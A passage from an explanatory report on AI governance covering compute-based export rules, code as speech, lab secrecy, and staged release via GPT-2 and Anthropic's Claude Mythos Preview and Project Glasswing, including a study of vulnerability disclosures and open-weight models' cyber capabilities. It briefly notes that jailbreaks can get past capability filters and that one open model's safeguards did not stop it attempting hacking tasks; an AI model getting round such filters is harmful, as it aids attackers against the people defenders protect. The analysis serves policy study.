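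Better training methods would also have made the threshold less effective. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or about 1.7 × 10^25 if the improvement is sixfold. Either model would have fallen below the threshold despite being as capable as one that needed a licence. BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold or base the rule on tests of what models can do.

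In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

In August 2026, the US export regulations in the eCFR still excluded published software and technology, with no exception for model weights. A US developer could therefore publish an open-weight model without an export licence. Unpublished weights can fall under the general regulations, so a company sending them abroad has to check the current control list, the destination and the recipient.

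### Free speech and computer code

A US law requiring people to get permission before posting training code would face a constitutional challenge. Several courts have held that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. US courts call a government order or licensing system that stops speech in advance a *prior restraint*, and they presume it unconstitutional.

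*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses three of the main cases. In Bernstein (1999), a mathematician challenged the export rules that stopped him from posting his encryption program, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In Junger (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In Corley (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

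The government could therefore defend a narrow restriction on what a program does, but would struggle to justify a general licensing system for AI research. An entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, with readable code and an explanation of the idea, resembles Bernstein's program. The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker because they are instructions to a machine that people cannot read as an explanation. The same paper suggests that restricting a company's commercial algorithms would also raise different concerns from Bernstein.

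These limits apply to the government. A laboratory can still require its employees to keep a method secret, and a sponsor can ask contestants to accept an embargo.

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

The strongest supporters of secrecy think laboratories are giving away a lead that matters to national security. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that companies need to protect algorithmic secrets immediately, even before their models are powerful enough for the weights to be a major target. A laboratory with a lead could use the time to test a dangerous capability and help defenders prepare, but secrecy does not oblige it to do either.

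Leads in AI may also be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Supporters of secrecy could reply that poor security helped China catch up. The gap on a test also shrinks as leading models approach the maximum score, so the figure may exaggerate how much the lead fell.

Secrecy may even encourage people to leave. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the publication rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to scientists. Staff also mentioned low morale and rivals' generous pay, so the effect of the rules is uncertain. But if an embargo drives researchers to competitors, they take with them some of the knowledge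 it was meant to protect.

Compartments concentrate knowledge inside a company as well. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. Fewer colleagues can then notice a mistake or object to a dangerous project.

Outsiders see still less. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published a six-page summary of the model three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports lawmakers' complaints that the summary contained no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part. The problem is worse for models that companies use internally before release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the public and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of these models at all.

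A company can keep its training methods secret and still let outsiders check its safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material under strict agreements and publish only their conclusions. The paper describes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. At the levels available now, auditors depend partly on what the company tells them and cannot rule out serious deception.

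## Staged release: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A developer that keeps its training methods secret still has to decide who may use the resulting models. In a *staged release*, the developer first gives a model to a small group, then widens access in steps. Between steps it can test the model, watch for misuse and let defenders prepare. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them.

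### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released the smallest in February 2019. It held back the others because it thought people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It then released a larger version every three months, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes.

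| Release | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small difference between the last two scores made the company more willing to publish the largest model.

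Cornell was one of four research partners that studied the larger GPT-2 models before their public release. Partners could not pass a model on or use it commercially. They reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any papers for a safety review 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

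OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest GPT-2 model, but considered this too unreliable to use on its own. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 1% of a million posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

OpenAI staff watched online forums where people organise spam and disinformation, and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no code for doing it. They could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who rarely plan in public. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse at any stage, so nobody can say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm.

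The delay did little to stop capable developers. OpenAI published its method in February, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated actors could rebuild the model from the description, and expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown University students who published a copy, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

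A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft of a company blog post had already leaked, with a warning that coming models could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

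The company had not trained the model to hack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a working paper from Queen Mary University of London, reports that the skill emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working without help. In AISI tests cited in the paper, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, although nobody was defending the network.

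Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, including some that might not be careful with them. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then, so it offered the model only for defensive work, through Project Glasswing, and did not put it on general sale. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations, which it did not name, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

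Firms in China and Russia could not join. Anthropic already refused to serve either country, and since September 2025 it had also refused companies elsewhere with majority owners in those countries. Independent researchers who earn bug bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software did not get the model either.

IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it would admit about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

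Anthropic chose the participants itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. One reason was that outside testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board could also have given access to defenders whom Anthropic had no commercial reason to choose, though it would have needed enough technical knowledge to judge them quickly.

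### Wider release with safeguards

Anthropic later released models of the same class more widely. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's products, but Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved Glasswing customers and others who pass vetting, including security professionals.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

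Restricting only some functions lets ordinary customers use the rest of the model, which Anthropic's original restriction on Mythos Preview did not allow. But restricting functions this way depends on filters, and someone who finds a jailbreak may get past them. With Mythos Preview, an attacker first had to obtain an account from one of a few dozen organisations.

Filters also have difficulty telling attackers from defenders, because both ask models to find flaws in code and show how to trigger them. Hugging Face had this problem when closed models refused to help it respond to a break-in. Vetting can solve the problem for defenders who apply in advance, but not for a company that discovers an attack before it has applied.

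### How Mosk measured the effect of early access

Public records of software flaws let Mosk check whether Glasswing helped. He collected all 176,384 flaws with a CVE number that became public between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affected. He used other records to identify who had found each flaw, which was possible for most of them, and to check whether attackers had used it.

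His main analysis compares 13 firms with access (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and could not get the model at any point. Mosk estimated the equation

ln(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + βA_it + ε_it

N_it is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. α_i captures the firm's usual level, δ_t captures anything that affects all firms in that month, and ε_it is chance variation. A_it is 1 if the firm officially has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures for firms with access. The method assumes that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate.

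Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms. That is about 36 more disclosed flaws per firm each month, on top of an average of 29 before the launch. Adding the few Russian firms in the data did not change the result.

The extra flaws included serious ones, with disclosures of high-impact flaws rising about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as those that crash a program. Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, the clearest sign that the model was responsible.

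### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview

The size of the estimate depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms Mosk identified by name | +90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, until May 2026 | +40% |
| An imaginary launch in April 2025 | −3% |

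The third row matters because Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell by almost half. This adjustment may subtract too much, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

The 40% figure covers only the first two months. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those months and grew later, so the two comparisons agree better than they seem to. Some of the 26 firms may have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in April, which would make the estimate too low.

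Anthropic chose its partners from among the world's largest software producers, not at random, and their disclosures might have pulled ahead anyway. The test using an imaginary launch a year earlier shows no such effect, and Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before access. Neither check rules out another cause that affected the same firms that spring. For example, a firm that heard Anthropic's warning might have moved more engineers to security work, which would explain part of the rise in its disclosures.

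Disclosure rules also differ in China, where since 2021 vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules would not bias the comparison if they stayed constant, but tightening them after the launch would make Glasswing look more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of tightening, as disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month. However, one private catalogue that assigns identifiers to many of these flaws issued far fewer from May to July (18 in July, down from 172 in April), which probably exaggerated the gap for those months.

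Mythos Preview itself therefore seems to have caused at most a doubling in these six months, and an increase of roughly half to two-thirds is easier to defend. Either would be a large effect for a single tool.

### Whether repairs kept up

More reports help only if engineers can fix the flaws. Mosk examined 658 flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such reports from researchers and records when it notifies the vendor. Firms with access fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Groups that distribute versions of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

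These figures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed, which may be most of them. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, they would need 21 months to disclose 10,000 flaws, the number that all partners had found within weeks. Some of those flaws belong to other organisations, so the size of the backlog is unknown, but engineers may well be finding flaws faster than they can repair them.

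The data also do not show whether users installed the fixes, which can take hospitals more than a year.

### What attackers and independent researchers did

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the partners' products within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor announced them.

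The number of exploited flaws did not change, even though their share of all disclosed flaws fell. Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose another 1,200 that no attacker uses, the share falls to 0.6%, but attackers have still exploited 14 flaws. Mosk gives the same explanation and calls the decline in the share suggestive rather than established. The comparison also relied on very few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 of the partners'.

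Publishing so many additional flaws did not cause an obvious wave of attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. If Glasswing removed flaws that attackers would have found later, the benefit would take time to appear, because attackers had prepared much of what they used in 2026 before the launch.

Independent researchers changed where they looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the partner firms who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had not worked on the partners' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop work altogether.

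If the change was a response to Glasswing, it spread some of the benefit to firms without access, but the effect is modest. Researchers who had mostly worked on partners' code each reported about one fewer flaw in that code every two years, and their reports may already have been declining before the launch. Even so, external reports about the partners' products roughly tripled, mostly from people who had received no credit in 2024.

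### How long the head start lasts

Glasswing's partners have an advantage until attackers can use a similar model without restrictions. The first similar model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model announced on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI restricted high-risk cyber uses in the public version, so attackers did not automatically gain the same ability, but Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview could not alone have kept that ability from them for long.

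Open-weight models are the greater concern because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a longer simulated network attack, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it ran fewer such tests.

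If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this prediction because it estimated the lag using closed models released before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, gives some idea of how quickly open models are following. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, which averaged 16. The best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was also asked to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Its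 safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, an open-weight model could occasionally do one of the things that had made Mythos Preview alarming. It was still much less reliable than Mythos Preview and could not write the most dangerous kind of exploit. Once a capable open model exists, price will not deter attackers for long. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

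A four-month head start leaves little time for repairs. Before Glasswing, the partners typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative. At that speed, even if a partner found a flaw on the first day, customers would have only about two weeks to install the fix before the head start ended. A seven-month head start would give them a little over three months. Vendors can fix urgent flaws faster, but Anthropic added its second group of organisations two months after the first, so that group had two months less.

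### Defenders without access

Selective access strengthens the defenders a company chooses and leaves other defenders relatively weaker. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control imposed by a private firm. If developers keep releasing their best models first to selected firms in selected countries, the security of a country's software will depend partly on foreign companies' decisions.

Supporters can answer that the partners' repairs also protect people outside the programme. A hospital in Shanghai that runs Windows gets the same fixes as one in Seattle. Excluded firms also have other tools, including Chinese models, though these were months behind. And wider access would create more chances for theft or misuse, because someone at any participating firm could use the model to attack other people's systems.

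The first answer does not cover products that the partners neither make nor use. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras made by companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Criminals take over large numbers of these devices and use them for further attacks, so excluding the manufacturers can harm people outside China too.

China's disclosure rules are a reason not to give those manufacturers the model, however. A manufacturer that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw would have to tell the government within two days, probably before a fix existed. A Glasswing partner could instead examine a Chinese router and report any flaws privately to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would still have to tell the government, but it would not have the model, and its customers would get the repairs. Somebody would have to pay for this work, since a partner gains little from fixing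 a competitor's product.

At launch, Anthropic excluded everyone it had not selected, including independent researchers, many of whom have long public records of reporting flaws responsibly. Checking thousands of individuals takes time, which may justify leaving them out for the first few weeks. After that, Anthropic could reasonably admit researchers based on their records of valid reports. Its later vetting process for security professionals is a partial step towards this.

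### Staging a training method

Apple's engineers could use Mythos Preview without learning how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic kept the weights on servers under its control, so it could monitor use, close an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can supervise a training method this way, because an engineer who understands it can use it on any rented cluster and explain it to a colleague.

Early access to a method would also be of little use to most defenders, and its inventor may not know there is a reason to withhold it. Mythos Preview learned to hack as a side effect of general improvements, so reviewing each improvement on its own would probably not have revealed the danger. Anthropic could measure it only once it had a finished model to test. Restricting the model at that point can still work, as long as the methods behind it have not already spread.

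OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published the method, and several groups rebuilt the model within six months. Rebuilding a model like Mythos Preview would cost far more, so fewer groups could do it, but they include the developers of large open-weight models.

Publishing a method can therefore shorten the head start that a staged release is meant to provide. For example, someone might publish a method that halves the compute needed for training and that the leading companies already have. If methods improve sixfold a year, followers short of compute could then catch up 4.6 months sooner, according to the waiting-time formula. The lag on cyber tasks is 4 to 7 months, so defenders could lose much of their head start, although followers would often save less time than this in practice.

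A developer that plans a staged release therefore has a reason to delay papers on the model's training methods, even if each paper looks harmless. Unlike most embargoes on a method, this one would have a natural end, because the developer could publish once defenders had repaired the flaws they found or an open-weight model had caught up.
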